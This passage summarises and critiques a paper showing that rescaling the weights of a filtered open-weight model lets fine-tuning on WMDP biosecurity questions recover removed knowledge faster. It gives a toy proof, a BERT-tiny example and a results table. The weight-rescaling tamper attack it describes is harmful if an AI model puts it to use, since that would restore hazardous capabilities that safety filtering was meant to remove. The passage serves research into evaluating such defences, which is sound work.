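In October 2026, Domenic Rosati and a partly different group applied the rescaling idea to the filtered models. Their paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), begins with a proof that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee slow learning. Its simplest example is a model that outputs $aX$, where $X$ is either $-1$ or $1$ and the task is to output $X$. When $a = 0$, the output contains no information about $X$. One step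 of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, which makes the model perfect at the task.

In a small experiment, an unlearned version of BERT-tiny needed 280 steps to relearn its task, but only 25 after a rescaling that left its output unchanged. The larger test used the original filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned on WMDP biosecurity questions for 293 steps with and without this kind of rescaling. The table gives averages over three runs.

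| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. The experiment shows that some of the filtered model's slowness came from how its weights happened to be scaled. But on held-out questions, which better reflect usable knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one. With only three runs, a gap of that size could be chance.

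The comparison also favours their conclusion, because they rescaled the filtered model to speed up its learning but did not rescale the unfiltered one, which might also have learned faster. By their own argument, a defence should be judged by the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can reach. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance* and used questions instead of biology papers, so it is unclear whether resistance to 10,000 steps of training on papers would survive rescaling.
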